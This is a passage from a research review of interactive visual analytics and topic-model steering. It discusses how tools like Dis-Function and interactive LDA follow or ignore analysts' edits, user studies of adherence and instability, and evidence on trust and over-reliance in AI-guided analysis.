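Tools also differ in whether they treat a drag as an instruction. Castor learns only from moves across a group's border, so a few pixels can determine whether a move counts. If an analyst drags some points to the left side of a group and others to the right, perhaps to split it, Castor treats this as looking around. In ForceSPIRE, an ordinary drag moves other documents but doesn't change the importance values of terms, but dropping a document onto one the analyst has pinned raises the value of every term the two share. In Dis-Function, no move counts until the analyst presses a button. The mental model an analyst forms with one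 of these tools will be wrong for the next.

### Whether tools have recovered people's intentions

The clearest test is the Dis-Function study, in which Brown and colleagues observed ten people from Tufts. The data described 178 wines of three classes by 13 real features. The researchers added ten features made of random numbers, which a good distance function should ignore. The tool coloured each wine by its true class because the participants were not wine experts, and the researchers told participants to move wines of the same colour closer together.

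All ten participants ended up with low weights on the random features. They were satisfied after 4 to 12 rounds (7.3 on average). The researchers then had a program guess each wine's class from its most similar wine. The program was right for 89% of the wines with equal weights and 92% to 97% with the participants' weights.

So the fitting works when the intention is simple and the features can express it, but the study doesn't support much more than that. The researchers gave every participant the same intention, and the right answer was visible in the colours. The accuracy test used the same wines whose classes the participants had seen, which favours their weights over equal ones. The study also didn't measure whether participants could tell what the tool had inferred from a particular drag.

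The participants also found that moving only a few points hardly changed the weights. This follows from the formula, because many sets of weights are consistent with a single drag, and the formula selects one that changes the other distances little. As a result, a drag whose meaning is clear to the analyst can have almost no effect.

A study by Dou and others, cited by Endert, Fiaux and North, examined participants' own intentions. Financial analysts explored transactions with the tool WireVis and recorded their reasoning. The tool's developers then tried to reconstruct that reasoning from a log of the analysts' actions, and they were right up to 82% of the time. This is an encouraging sign of how much information actions contain. But the developers knew the tool and could use common sense, and a procedure that fits weights has neither advantage. The 82% figure is also the best result, so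 it is a poor guide to typical accuracy.

The evidence for ForceSPIRE in its 2012 paper comes from a single session. A computer science student spent 70 minutes on 50 fictional intelligence reports and found the terrorist plot hidden in them. His searches, highlights and notes added 39 terms to the 89 that the software had extracted. Reports about rented trucks gathered between the places he had pinned for different cities, which helped him see how the events were connected. He might have found the plot by searching and reading, without any reweighting. Endert, Fiaux and North acknowledge that claims about the tool's effectiveness need a formal study.

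### Inferring intent or asking for it

One reason for a tool to infer what analysts mean is that setting a model's controls by hand is hard. The controls for a method like principal component analysis mean little to most analysts. Even with better labels, there would be too many to set, such as 85 sliders for a dataset about animals or 128 for the terms in a set of intelligence reports.

Early in an analysis, people often sense that two documents belong together before they can say why. A slider requires them to work out the reason first. With semantic interaction, they can put the documents side by side and see which others follow, which may help them find the reason. This seems to me the stronger of the two arguments, because it would hold even for an analyst who understood the mathematics.

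The case for explicit controls is that they leave less to guess. A slider marked "price" changes only the weight of price, so the analyst doesn't have to infer what else changed, but she may still not foresee what the map will look like. Dragging leaves more for her to work out, although it appears not to. Wenskovitch, Fallon and colleagues, in *Beyond Visual Analytics*, observe that an analyst who teaches a model through feedback has to work out what form the feedback should take and then monitor how the output changes. The Andromeda novices who did not know they had to highlight the giraffe had trouble with the first of these tasks.

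The same paper warns that people who hand over control may monitor a system less well and struggle to step in when it fails. The warning draws on research into automation in general. It applies only loosely to an analyst who drags a point, since she is actively involved, and better to tools that learn from searches and highlights she did not intend as instructions.

How much the tool has to infer depends largely on whether the analyst can name what she means. If she wants the map to ignore price, she can do that in one move with a slider, and there is no good reason to make her drag flats around until the tool works it out. But when she knows only that two flats belong together, no slider can express that, so the tool has to do some inference.

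A tool can offer both. Dis-Function shows the current weights as a bar chart, and Andromeda lets the analyst drag points or set the weights directly. After moving flat A, she could see from the bars that the weight on size had jumped to 0.9 and realise that the tool had inferred something she didn't mean. This check takes seconds with three features but is hardly practical with thousands of words, where she would need a preview or some other summary of what the tool had inferred.

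A tool can also use more precise gestures, such as a double-click to mark whether the start or the destination of a drag matters. Wenskovitch and colleagues see a trade-off, because precise gestures are hard to remember and perform, while easy ones are ambiguous. Typed commands and labelled buttons avoid much of the ambiguity, but the model may still fail to follow a clear request. For example, it may leave out a word that the analyst has added to a topic.

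## When the model ignores a request or changes something else

The complaints analyst has now fitted a topic model to her 8,000 complaints and is reading the word list for failed deliveries. She remembers a few customers writing about drones, so she asks the tool to add "drone" to the topic. Researchers call a single requested change like this a refinement. Other refinements remove or reorder words, remove a document, or merge, split or create topics. The tool does not have to guess what she means this time, but "drone" may still not appear in the list, and words may change in topics she never opened.

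The model can ignore a user's request or change something else even when the software is working correctly, because it has to fit both her request and the complaints she is analyzing, and the two may conflict.

### How a refinement enters the model

Latent Dirichlet allocation assigns every occurrence of every word to a topic. A common way to fit it, Gibbs sampling, passes through the collection many times and draws a new topic at random for each occurrence. The chance of drawing topic *t* is proportional to

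$$(n_{d,t} + \alpha)\,\frac{n_{w,t} + \beta}{n_t + V\beta}$$

Here *n_{d,t}* is the number of other words in the same document that currently belong to topic *t*, and *n_{w,t}* is the number of times the word belongs to *t* anywhere in the collection. *n_t* is the topic's size, and *V* is the number of different words. The priors α and β are small numbers that give every topic some chance.

Suppose "lost" appears in a complaint where four other words are assigned to the delivery topic and one to the refund topic. The two topics are equally large, and elsewhere "lost" is assigned to delivery 90 times and to refunds 10 times. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.01, the weights are 4.1 × 90.01 for delivery and 1.1 × 10.01 for refunds. A random draw then assigns the word to delivery about 97% of the time and to refunds about 3%, so another pass can give a different result even if nobody has edited anything.

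*Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* (Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2019) describes a refinement as two operations. The tool first "forgets" some of what the model has learned by cancelling the topic assignments of the words involved. It then injects the request into the model. The paper compares two ways of injecting it.

An informed prior gives the word its own, much larger β in the chosen topic. Since the formula adds β to a count, the effect is the same as if the word had occurred there more often. Suppose "drone" occurs 12 times in all the complaints, five of them in the delivery topic, where the top word, "driver", has a count of 900. The tool adds 895 to the prior of "drone", which makes the two words equal. Sampling then moves the other seven occurrences into the topic, and "drone" goes to the top of the list. Anyone who reads the list will think that failed deliveries are largely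 about drones.

A constraint that assigns "drone" to the delivery topic multiplies the chance of putting the word in any other topic by one hundred-millionth, so all 12 occurrences end up under delivery. But the constraint does not add occurrences, so if the twentieth and last word shown for the topic has a count of 150, "drone" will not appear on the screen.

Kumar and colleagues show the same contrast with real data. In a model of news articles, they added "injustice" to a topic about law, where it had ranked 1,035th. The informed prior moved the word to first place, and the constraint moved it to 631st. Without a prior, it could not have ranked higher than 631st, even with every occurrence in the law topic.

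Gao, Norkute and Agrawal (2024), in *Evaluating Interactive Topic Models in Applied Settings*, chose another method for a tool at Thomson Reuters. Their tool raises the word's count only temporarily, draws new topics for the affected occurrences, and keeps the results. They accepted giving people less control to keep the model faithful to the documents. They also labelled the buttons "promote" and "demote" instead of "add" and "delete", which sets lower expectations. Fang, Alqazlan and colleagues (2023), in *A User-Centered, Interactive, Human-in-the-Loop Topic Modelling System*, address the conflict by suggesting words to the analyst that the documents support.

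Removing a word from a topic is easier than adding one because it needs no evidence from the documents. But the model still has to assign each occurrence of the word to a topic. If the analyst removes "rude" from the delivery topic, its occurrences move to other topics, and the word may appear in another topic's list. Some side effects are therefore unavoidable, however well the tool carries out the request.

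### Why the tool stops early

After each refinement, the tool must rerun the fitting procedure. Ideally it would continue until the model stops changing, but the analyst would have to wait. Kumar and colleagues stopped after at most 20 passes of Gibbs sampling. They also tested variational inference, which computes probabilities for each assignment instead of drawing one at random, and allowed it three rounds. Fitting a model from scratch takes far longer, and in a later study with the same methods, the researchers used 300 passes or 30 rounds for the starting models.

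In terms of Díaz and colleagues' equation, the tool may redraw the screen before *f* reaches zero. The next refinement then starts from a model that is still changing, so some changes after the analyst's second edit may be delayed effects of her first. She can't tell from the word lists which edit caused a change.

### Measuring adherence and instability

Adherence is how far the model carries out the change the analyst asked for. Kumar and colleagues introduced the measure under the name "control". For a refinement that moves a word, it compares the change in rank with the change requested:

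$$\text{adherence} = \frac{r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{after}}}{r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{requested}}}$$

If the analyst drags a word from sixth place to fourth and it ends up seventh, the adherence score is (6 − 7)/(6 − 4) = −0.5. A score of 1 means the model did exactly what she asked, and a word that overshoots scores above 1. For a new topic, the score is the share of the analyst's seed words that end up in it, and deleting a topic always scores 1.

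The adherence score can increase without a visible change on the screen. "Injustice" climbed 404 places under the constraint, which is an adherence of about 0.4 if the goal was first place, but anyone looking at the top of the list would have seen no change. A word that rose from 1,035th to 25th would score 0.98 and still not appear in a list of the top 20.

Instability is how much the model changes in parts the analyst did not touch. *Digging into User Control* (Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) measures it by comparing the top 20 words of each untouched topic before and after a refinement. If 3 of the 20 are new, that topic scores 0.15, and the refinement's instability is the average over all untouched topics. Because it is an average, one ruined topic among nine can go unnoticed. The measure also does not count changes in the order of the 20 words, or documents that move between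 topics.

Topics can have low instability and still be wrong. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) argues that repeated runs of the same model can agree without finding the themes that are actually in the documents.

### Whether more control costs quality

Kumar and colleagues compared three systems on 7,000 *Guardian* articles, using a program to choose the edits. Two systems used Gibbs sampling, one with informed priors and the other with constraints, and the third combined informed priors with variational inference. All three removed words almost perfectly. They differed most when the program created a topic from randomly chosen words. The two systems with informed priors scored 0.98 and 1.0 for adherence, but the constraint system scored only 0.08 because the articles contained no such topic. When the words belonged together, the constraint system scored 0.81.

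An adherence of 1.0 on random words should not count as a success, because the system has produced a topic that does not exist in the articles. An analyst with a mistaken hunch would see it confirmed. Kumar and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that control may not be desirable when a person's wishes conflict with the data.

They conclude that informed priors give more control and constraints give better topics. The claim about control is well supported for adding words and creating topics, but the evidence for better topics is weaker. Constraints scored best on coherence (how well a topic's words go together) for five of the seven refinements. However, no average change was larger than about 0.0013 on a scale that runs up to 1, and under constraints the changes varied from one trial to the next by more than their average size.

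### Twelve people and a fast tool

In 2018, Smith, Kumar and colleagues watched twelve people, nine of them new to topic models, use an informed-prior system. They spent up to 20 minutes refining ten topics from 9,178 angry tweets to US airlines, thinking aloud as they worked and answering questions afterwards. Renner's dissertation, *Designing for the Human in the Loop* (2020), reprints the study as a chapter (Smith, Renner and Smith-Renner are the same researcher).

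The tool responded in less than two-thirds of a second, and participants mostly agreed that it had applied their refinements as expected (5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7). They were much more divided about whether it had changed anything else. Of the twelve participants, eight noticed unrequested changes; two liked them, three were neutral and three disliked them. One who liked them said the words that replaced the ones he had removed made the model better. Another participant had been happy with a topic until it changed, and asked for a way to freeze it.

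Four participants said keeping track of the changes was the most frustrating problem, three named instability and one named lack of control. The average agreement with "I was able to remember what the model looked like before my updates" was only 3.7. An analyst who can't remember the old list can't tell what changed, so some participants may have missed changes that would have annoyed them.

None of the twelve participants distrusted the system, and Renner thought that some trusted it too much. One was puzzled by a word in a topic but reasoned that "if the system coughed it up, there must be a reason for it". Another saw the words she had added jump to the top of the list and objected that the system should not always give her words more importance, because she could be wrong. Hers was the most accurate remark in the study about how the system worked, since the informed prior had put her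 words there.

A study of twelve people in one short session can show that such reactions exist, but not how common they are. All twelve used the same system, so the study could not show whether they would have reacted differently to one that followed requests more reliably or was more stable.

### Ninety-five people and three slow tools

Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) therefore took Kumar and colleagues' three systems, gave them the same interface and recruited 100 people from the freelance platform Upwork. They paid each person $20 to spend about half an hour organising the airline tweets for an imaginary travel blog. They excluded five people who had made too many mistakes about which refinements they had used, which left 95. Participants made 31 changes on average.

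| | Informed priors, Gibbs sampling | Constraints, Gibbs sampling | Informed priors, variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 31 | 33 | 31 |
| Adherence | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Instability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seconds per update | 15.2 | 19.3 | 20.4 |
| "The tool made the changes I asked it to make" (1–7) | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| "The tool made unexpected changes" (1–7) | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

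The systems differed significantly in adherence, instability and speed, but of these differences, participants' ratings reflected only the one in adherence. Participants noticed that difference most for the refinements that are easiest to check. When they added a word, adherence was 0.62 with constraints and at least 0.96 with informed priors, and they rated the constraint system clearly lower. When they reordered words, adherence with constraints was only 0.06. One participant using the informed-prior system with Gibbs sampling tried the same reordering three times without success, although reordering worked better on average in that system.

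Reordering words is unreliable even with informed priors, probably because the new prior can leave two words tied. In an example from Renner, one word has a count of 10 and the word below it has 6. To move the lower word up, the tool raises its prior from 0.01 to 4.01. The count and prior then add up to 10.01 for both words, so the next few passes of random sampling decide which comes first.

Participants noticed less when they created topics. The constraint system put only about half of their seed words into the new topic, while the other two systems put in all of them, yet people rated the three systems about equally. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that a topic with some of the requested words may look good enough. There was also little data to compare, with only about one created topic for every two participants.

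#### Why few people noticed side effects

An instability of 0.12 means that each refinement replaced an average of 2.4 of the 20 top words in each untouched topic. With nine untouched topics, that is about 22 words per edit, compared with about five in the stable system. People did not notice this large difference, but the interface hid most of it. It listed 20 words for the open topic and only three for each of the others. A participant could see at once that an added word was missing, but had to open the other topics and remember their old lists to find a side effect.

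The most stable system also received the highest stability ratings. Smith-Renner and colleagues report a p-value of .105 for the difference, but their test statistic, 5.6 with two degrees of freedom, corresponds to about .06. Both values are above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. With about 30 people per system and widely varying answers, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

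The instability figures also probably include some changes that users' edits did not cause. Gibbs sampling redraws assignments at random, so some of the 22 words could have changed in an update without an edit. Variational inference makes no random draws, which probably explains much of its low score. Smith-Renner and colleagues do not report how much the topics change when the tool updates without an edit. A participant who attributed every change to her own refinement may therefore have been wrong about some of them.

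When the researchers asked what had been unexpected, 35 of the 95 participants described a lack of control, such as a refinement that did not take effect. Another 22 mentioned slowness, 12 mentioned instability, and 20 said that nothing had been unexpected. These answers are the closest the study comes to counting automation surprises. People reported ignored requests almost three times as often as side effects, although side effects had looked like the most likely kind of surprise in steerable tools generally. Side effects probably happened more often, since nearly every edit under Gibbs sampling would have caused some, but people are not surprised by changes in topics they do not have open.

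Again, the participants who did notice instability disagreed about it. One had not expected the word list to update after they added a word but "thought that was cool". Another removed a word, found it in a later topic and called this bad machine learning, although the model has to assign a removed word's occurrences to some other topic. Two people listed instability as something they liked, and two listed it as something they disliked.

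#### Slowness, effort and trust

Participants most often disliked the wait, which 42 mentioned, followed by the lack of control, which 21 mentioned. A rough estimate, multiplying the average number of edits by the average update time, is that people using informed priors with Gibbs sampling spent about a quarter of their session waiting, and those using variational inference more than a third. Seven of the twelve participants in 2018 had thought that a ten-second wait would do no harm or even help. The waits in 2020 were longer, and one participant said the faster tutorial had created false expectations.

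Slowness may also explain why participants did not rate the three systems differently on speed. All three took more than ten seconds, and Endert and colleagues expect a wait that long to break a train of thought. Beyond ten seconds, the difference between 15 and 20 may not matter much.

People using constraints stopped soonest, after 31 minutes on average, compared with 33 and 35 minutes for the other groups. Smith-Renner and colleagues suspect that these participants gave up because the system seemed to ignore their input. Slow updates alone can't explain why they stopped sooner, because the group with the slowest updates worked longest. But the difference is only a few minutes and barely significant, and the instructions asked everyone to spend about 30 minutes, so the explanation remains a guess.

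Thirty-six people used undo a total of 58 times, most often after deleting a topic, a refinement that every system carries out perfectly. They were probably trying things out or had changed their minds, rather than objecting to what the model did.

Trust, frustration, confidence and ease of use did not differ significantly between the systems. The average agreement with "I trusted that the tool would update the organization of tweets well" was 5.3 out of 7. Participants could therefore notice that a tool followed their instructions less closely without reporting less trust in it. Similarly, most of the Dutch pilots said that a surprise had not changed their trust.

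That is evidence against a strong, immediate effect of low adherence on trust, but it does not rule out a smaller or slower one. Even the least adherent system scored 0.70. The blog was imaginary, the session was short, and each person saw only one system, so they had nothing to compare it with. Smith-Renner and colleagues expect that people would care more about model quality if they worked longer or with their own data.

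### Whether the edits improved the topics

Of the participants, 98% thought that their final model was better than the one they started with, but measured coherence rose for only 42%. This is poor evidence that most people made their models worse without knowing it.

The study measures coherence by how often a topic's top words occur together in Wikipedia. For two words *a* and *b*, the usual formula is

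$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

where *p(a,b)* is the chance of finding both words in the same short stretch of text. The result is 0 if the words meet as often as chance predicts and 1 if they only ever occur together. A topic's score is the average over pairs of its top words, and a model's score is the average over its topics.

The final models in the three groups scored between 0.0057 and 0.0074. The scores are low partly because the tweets contain many words that Wikipedia does not. A 6% change in scores this low is about 0.0004.

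The paper also reports the change inconsistently. Smith-Renner and colleagues write that coherence declined on average, but their results table shows average gains of 6% for informed priors with Gibbs sampling and 4% for constraints, and a loss of 7% for variational inference, which comes to a gain of about 1% over all participants. Both could be true if the text refers to absolute changes, because a model that starts near zero can gain a large percentage from a tiny improvement, but they don't specify which they mean. The changes also varied so much between participants, with standard deviations of 30 to 42 percentage points, that neither an average gain nor an average loss is well established.

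A useful change can lower a model's average coherence. Suppose a model has ten topics, two about lost luggage with coherence scores of 0.045 each and eight others with scores of 0.020, for an average of 0.025. If an analyst merges the two luggage topics and the merged topic keeps its score of 0.045, the average over nine topics falls to about 0.023. Nearly half of the participants named merging as the most useful refinement, often because several topics in their model meant the same thing. Smith-Renner and colleagues themselves criticise coherence for ignoring the documents and for giving every topic equal weight when people may care about only a few.

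The participants' opinion is no better a measure. They were judging half an hour of their own work, and people tend to value what they make themselves. Nobody else compared the models before and after. In 2018, measured coherence had risen slightly, from 0.024 to an average of 0.027, with the same tweets and a similar informed-prior system.

Gao and colleagues came closer to a fair test, though with only two analysts. Each worked at Thomson Reuters and spent three to six hours refining a model of about 10,000 answers to the company's staff survey. The researchers measured coherence against those answers instead of Wikipedia, and also against about 2,000 later answers that neither analyst had used. Both refined models scored higher than the original on both sets. The model that improved more on the first set improved less on the second, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting,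 where a model follows the details of one set of documents too closely to work well on the next. An analyst who will reuse her topics on next year's complaints should therefore test them on complaints she did not see while editing.

### Newer tools

All these measurements of adherence and instability come from versions of latent Dirichlet allocation, a method from 2003. Many newer tools group embeddings or have a language model write the topics, and the two measures don't transfer directly to them. For example, a topic described by a sentence has no ranked list of words. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) adds that coherence does not apply to topics written by language models. A workable substitute would be to count documents, for example the share of complaints in untouched groups that change group after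 an edit.

By that count, splitting a group in *Perspectives* should cause no instability, because the documents in every other group stay where they are. But whenever an edit adds documents to a group or removes them, the tool recomputes the group's keywords and has a language model rewrite its name and description. An analyst who moves three misplaced complaints out of a group may find the group renamed. Fischer and Biemann evaluated the accuracy of the maps but not how people respond to such changes.

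Li and colleagues tested 120 people on four tools for exploring either bills from the US Congress or invented science-fiction stories. One tool used latent Dirichlet allocation, and two had a language model generate topics on its own. In the fourth, BASS, the language model suggested three labels for a document and the participant approved, changed or rejected them. A second program then applied the labels to the documents nobody had read. Independent judges preferred the answers people wrote with BASS, though its users complained about the effort.

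An approved label in BASS is the label the person wanted, so the tool follows her request perfectly for the documents she reads. The labels of unread documents are less certain. If she creates a new label, the tool retrains the second program from scratch, which may change them. Li and colleagues did not measure how many of these labels changed.

Their participants approved 93% of the suggested labels for the bills but only 62% for the stories. The gap may reflect what GPT-4 learned in training. When the researchers asked it to name likely topics without showing it any documents, more than 95% of its topics for the bills matched the official categories, but none of its topics for the stories matched the stories' categories. Latent Dirichlet allocation balances a request only against the documents, whereas a language model also draws on its training, so an analyst whose request has no effect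 has one more possible cause to consider. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4 and may follow instructions better, but they would still have learned a great deal before they were given her complaints.

Researchers who analyse interviews and other texts by hand have similar worries. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025), participants doubted that the codes a language model generates (its labels for passages) were reliable and stable. *DeTAILS* (2025) describes a tool that addresses this by having the researcher review and edit the list of codes before the next step. She can then correct a list that does not match her request, provided she notices what is wrong.

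## Mismatches the analyst does not notice

An analyst who notices that an edit went wrong can undo it or investigate. If she does not notice, she builds her next edits on the mistake and carries it into her report. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' study of three slow tools, few participants noticed the side effects of their edits, and 98% thought they had improved the model, although its measured coherence rose for only 42%. Mismatches that never surprise the analyst may therefore do more harm than those that do. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from studies of how much edits change a model and how often people accept wrong output, not from reports that went wrong.

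### How large a change looks

Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, propose that important changes in the data should cause noticeable changes in a chart, and that unimportant ones should not. They write the idea as an equation:

$$v \circ r_2 \circ \alpha = \omega \circ v \circ r_1$$

Each side of the equation reads from right to left. On the left, someone changes the data (α), the computer stores the result (*r₂*), and the software draws it (*v*). On the right, the computer stores and draws the original data, and the picture then changes (ω). For any α, some ω makes the two sides equal. The designer has to ask whether ω is as noticeable as α is important.

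A chart can misrepresent a change in its data in two ways. First, a trivial change may rearrange the whole picture. Kindlmann and Scheidegger show a diagram of items connected by arrows, then add a few arrows that do not alter which items come before which. A layout that places the items as if springs connected them rearranges completely, while one that uses height to show rank does not. Second, a drastic change may leave the picture looking the same. Kindlmann and Scheidegger call the changes that a chart cannot show its "confuser". Smith-Renner and colleagues' tool listed only three words for each unopened topic, so any change from the fourth word down belonged to the confuser.

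*User Ex Machina* (Crisan and Correll, 2021) applies the principle to steering, where the analyst's expectations also matter. She may stop trusting the model if she removes a few rare words and every topic changes. She may also feel that she has no control if she drastically changes the number of topics and sees almost no difference.

A model may change more or less than the analyst expected. She is likely to miss this mismatch if the display changes about as much as she expected. If the display changes far more or less than that, she has a reason to investigate.

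### What 167 simulated edits did

Crisan and Correll's study used a program instead of human participants. The program made one edit at a time to a topic model and measured how far the result moved from an unedited baseline. The main data set was 9,160 Reuters news articles, each with one topic assigned by hand. The largest of these topics had 3,923 articles and the smallest had one.

To build the baseline, the program split the articles into single words and dropped numbers, very short words and stop words such as "the". It then reduced the remaining words to their stems, so that "deliver" and "delivered" counted as one word. Finally, it fitted latent Dirichlet allocation and placed each article in its most probable topic.

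| Simulated edit | Values tried | What the program reran |
|---|---|---|
| Keep stop words, or alter the list of them | About 30 random lists | Everything |
| Skip stemming | On or off | Everything |
| Remove rare words | Five thresholds, 0.01% to 10% | Everything |
| Remove very common words | Six thresholds, 50% to 99% | Everything |
| Remove documents | 5% to 50% of the collection | Everything |
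| Change the number of topics | 30 random values, from 2 to at most 100 | The topic model |
| Split a topic | Up to 30 random topics | Only the groups and the scores |
| Merge topics | 2 to 10 random topics | Only the groups and the scores |

Crisan and Correll scored each run on eight measures. One, which they call accuracy, takes each hand-assigned topic and finds the largest share of its articles that ended up in the same group. Others measure how pure the groups are, or how similar the documents within a group are to one another. The impact of an edit is the average change across all eight:

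$$S_r = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} |b_i - r_i|$$

Here *b* is the baseline's value on a measure and *r* is the value after the edit. Most of the measures run from 0 to 1. The formula does not distinguish improvements from declines, and the score can be 0 even when the grouping has changed, because two different groupings can have the same values on all eight measures.

Removing words that appear in more than 75% of the articles had an impact close to 0, and leaving out stemming had an impact of 0.01. The largest impact, 0.19, came from removing every word that appears in fewer than 10% of the articles, which left only words found in at least 916 articles. Changing the number of topics mattered less than Crisan and Correll had expected. They got a large effect only when they asked for as few as 7 topics in a collection with about 65.

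They repeated the simulation on the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers about COVID-19. These had no hand-assigned topics, so they used the baseline's own groups as the standard. Edits generally had larger effects than on the Reuters articles, and removing very common words, one of the least disruptive edits there, was the most disruptive here. An analyst who has learned from one collection which edits cause little disruption could be wrong about the next.

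In both collections, edits to data preparation changed the model most. Crisan and Correll compare adjusting clusters afterwards to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. This overstates the difference, partly because of how they set up the simulation. The program did not refit the model after a split or a merge, and splitting one random topic out of about 65 can move only a limited number of articles. The top score also came from a threshold that they consider outside common practice. Almost all the edits to the Reuters model made it worse, but the program chose them at random, whereas an analyst would choose edits for a reason.

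Early choices can matter a great deal and are easy to forget. Suppose the complaints tool removes words found in fewer than 1% of its 8,000 complaints, or fewer than 80. "Drone" occurs only 12 times, so the tool removes it before the analyst starts work. When she tries to add it to the delivery topic, nothing happens. The topic lists don't show that the word was removed, so she may wrongly conclude that the tool ignores her edits or that drones don't matter.

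#### What the display showed

Crisan and Correll also displayed the results on a dashboard like those in common tools. It had a pie chart of topic sizes, a grid of the top ten words across the five largest topics, and lists of the leading words and documents.

They found both kinds of failure. A topic's number often changed when the topic itself had hardly changed, and the grid could show words in a new order, or even a completely different set of words, after an edit that had little effect on performance. But the top words of the largest topics stayed much the same unless the edit was extreme. The pie chart nearly always showed one dominant topic and many small ones. Merging topics or reducing their number mostly affected the small ones, where a change might be too slight to see.

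This part of the evidence is weaker than the scores, because Crisan and Correll judged the pictures by eye and did not count how often the display was misleading. In the examples they print, the display works as it should at the extremes: the edit with almost no impact looks almost identical to the baseline, and the edit with the largest impact looks very different. The problem is with edits whose impact falls between these two, and they say they still need experiments with people to find out which changes anyone would notice.

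### Edits that change only the display

When an analyst removes a word from a topic, the tool can add the word to the stop list or change its probability, then refit the model. It can also just hide the word. Crisan and Correll write that many topic-modelling systems make superficial changes like this, which give people "a sense of control" without meaningfully altering the model. They don't give a count, so it is unclear how common this is.

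Cosmetic edits such as renaming a topic or moving it up the list are harmless, because they should not affect the model and nobody would expect them to. But removing a word seems like a correction. If the analyst removes "rude" from the delivery topic and the tool only hides the word, complaints about rude counter staff stay in that topic. She may then report the topic's size as the number of failed deliveries, believing that she has removed those complaints.

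In this case the display changed as the analyst expected but the model did not change, so nothing prompts her to check. A researcher who calculated Kumar and colleagues' adherence score from the word list on the screen would also miss the problem, because removing a word only from the display would score perfectly. To detect it, the researcher has to look at which documents moved.

Hiding a word can still be the right choice, for example when the analyst only wants a cleaner chart for a presentation. The tool needs to label the action as hiding so that she doesn't think she has retrained the model.

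### Accepting too much and too little

An unnoticed mismatch does less harm if the analyst checks the output anyway. Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is the analyst's attitude that the system will help her reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain, and reliance is whether she accepts, checks or rejects its output. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Calibration is how closely her trust matches the system's actual performance.

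#### A classifier that never learned

*In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) examines active learning, in which a program selects items for a person to label. Programs usually select the items they predict with the least confidence, because those labels improve their predictions most. The person therefore sees the program when it performs worst.

The experiment had 605 valid participants, who judged whether photographs showed a particular breed of dog. Each person "trained" a classifier by accepting or changing its labels on 25 images. They saw one of five selections of images: random, all low confidence, all high confidence, low to high confidence, or high to low confidence. Each person was also assigned one of seven conditions for displaying the classifier's confidence, including no display, a percentage, bar charts and a map of all the images. After a ten-second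 progress bar, they judged the classifier's labels for 25 new images without a confidence display.

The update was fake, because the classifier was a simulation based on how well earlier participants had recognised each image and did not use anyone's corrections. It performed equally well in every condition, but people who had trained it on low-confidence images changed 22% of its labels in the test, compared with 11% for those who had seen only high-confidence images and 17% or 18% for the rest. Average trust afterwards was 3.98 out of 7 in the low-confidence group and 4.87 in the high-confidence group.

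The confidence displays made a difference only in combination with particular selections of images, and Iuzzolino and colleagues conclude that the choice of images matters much more than the display. Their conclusion applies to trust that people carry over from training. The study can't show whether a confidence display helps at the moment of decision, because nobody had one during the test.

The paper treats fewer changed labels as a sign of trust and suggests that systems include more confident examples where long-term trust matters, but its own figures give reason for caution. Average confidence for the three pairs of breeds was 82%, 71% and 81%, and the simulated classifier was right about as often as its confidence implied. If the test images were typical, it was wrong about 22% of the time, and people who changed only 11% of the labels left at least half of the errors in place. The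 more suspicious group changed about as many labels as were wrong, but the paper does not report whether they changed the incorrect ones.

#### Suggestions on a map

Alvitta Ottley's group at Washington University in St. Louis has found both under-reliance and over-reliance in a visual analytics task. Participants had up to ten minutes to mark as many social media posts about an epidemic as they could find on a map of a fictional city. Each mark retrained the tool's model, so participants steered it implicitly. The tool then highlighted ten other posts that might be relevant.

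*Guided Data Discovery in Interactive Visualizations via Active Search* (Monadjemi, Chai and colleagues, 2020) describes the earlier experiment, in which 49 people received suggestions and 74 did not. Nine of the 49 never marked a suggested post, although about 82% of the posts suggested to them were relevant. The 40 who used suggestions found 73 relevant posts on average, compared with 54 for those who received none. This comparison favors the tool because it leaves out the nine who ignored the suggestions, and people who accept help may also be more diligent.

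The later experiment, reported in *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024), included 392 participants in its analysis. About 36% of the posts were relevant in the easy task and only 9% in the hard one. Suggestions appeared as dots, either plain or with a confidence percentage, the most influential keyword, or both. People took a suggestion from 50% of the batches in the easy task and 57% in the hard task, although the hard task's suggestions were less accurate. The extra information had no detectable effect on how often people used suggestions, how often they accepted irrelevant ones, or how much they said they trusted the tool.

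Ha and colleagues report more over-reliance in the hard task, but the rates were low. Of the suggestions people accepted, 2.97% were irrelevant in the hard task and 1.45% in the easy one. The difference need not mean that people became less careful, because equally careful people will accept about twice as many wrong suggestions if twice as many are wrong. Checking was also very easy, because participants could read a whole post by pointing at it, whereas an analyst cannot check a topic of 900 complaints that way.

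The suggestions also helped people collect posts more than they helped them understand the outbreak. Ottley reports in her slides for *Balancing Trust and Over-Reliance in Visual Analytics* that people's success in identifying how the epidemic spread did not depend on having the suggestions.

#### Newer evidence

*Guidance Source Matters* (Narechania, Endert and Sinha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 87 people chose columns from an unfamiliar data set for a report on what drives sales. Most could request up to ten suggestions, seven relevant and three irrelevant. The researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI, and told others that they came from an expert or a group of analysts. The rest received either suggestions with no stated source or no suggestions.

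Participants interacted most with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. After receiving them, the median participant interacted with the suggested columns 31 more times than before, compared with 14 when the label was an expert and 12.5 when it was a group. Only the difference between the AI and the group was statistically significant, with 17 or 18 people per condition. Participants in the AI condition also reported both more benefit and more regret afterwards. These results are some evidence against a general claim that people accept whatever an AI gives them, but clicks only show attention, and someone can look at a bad suggestion several times and still accept it.

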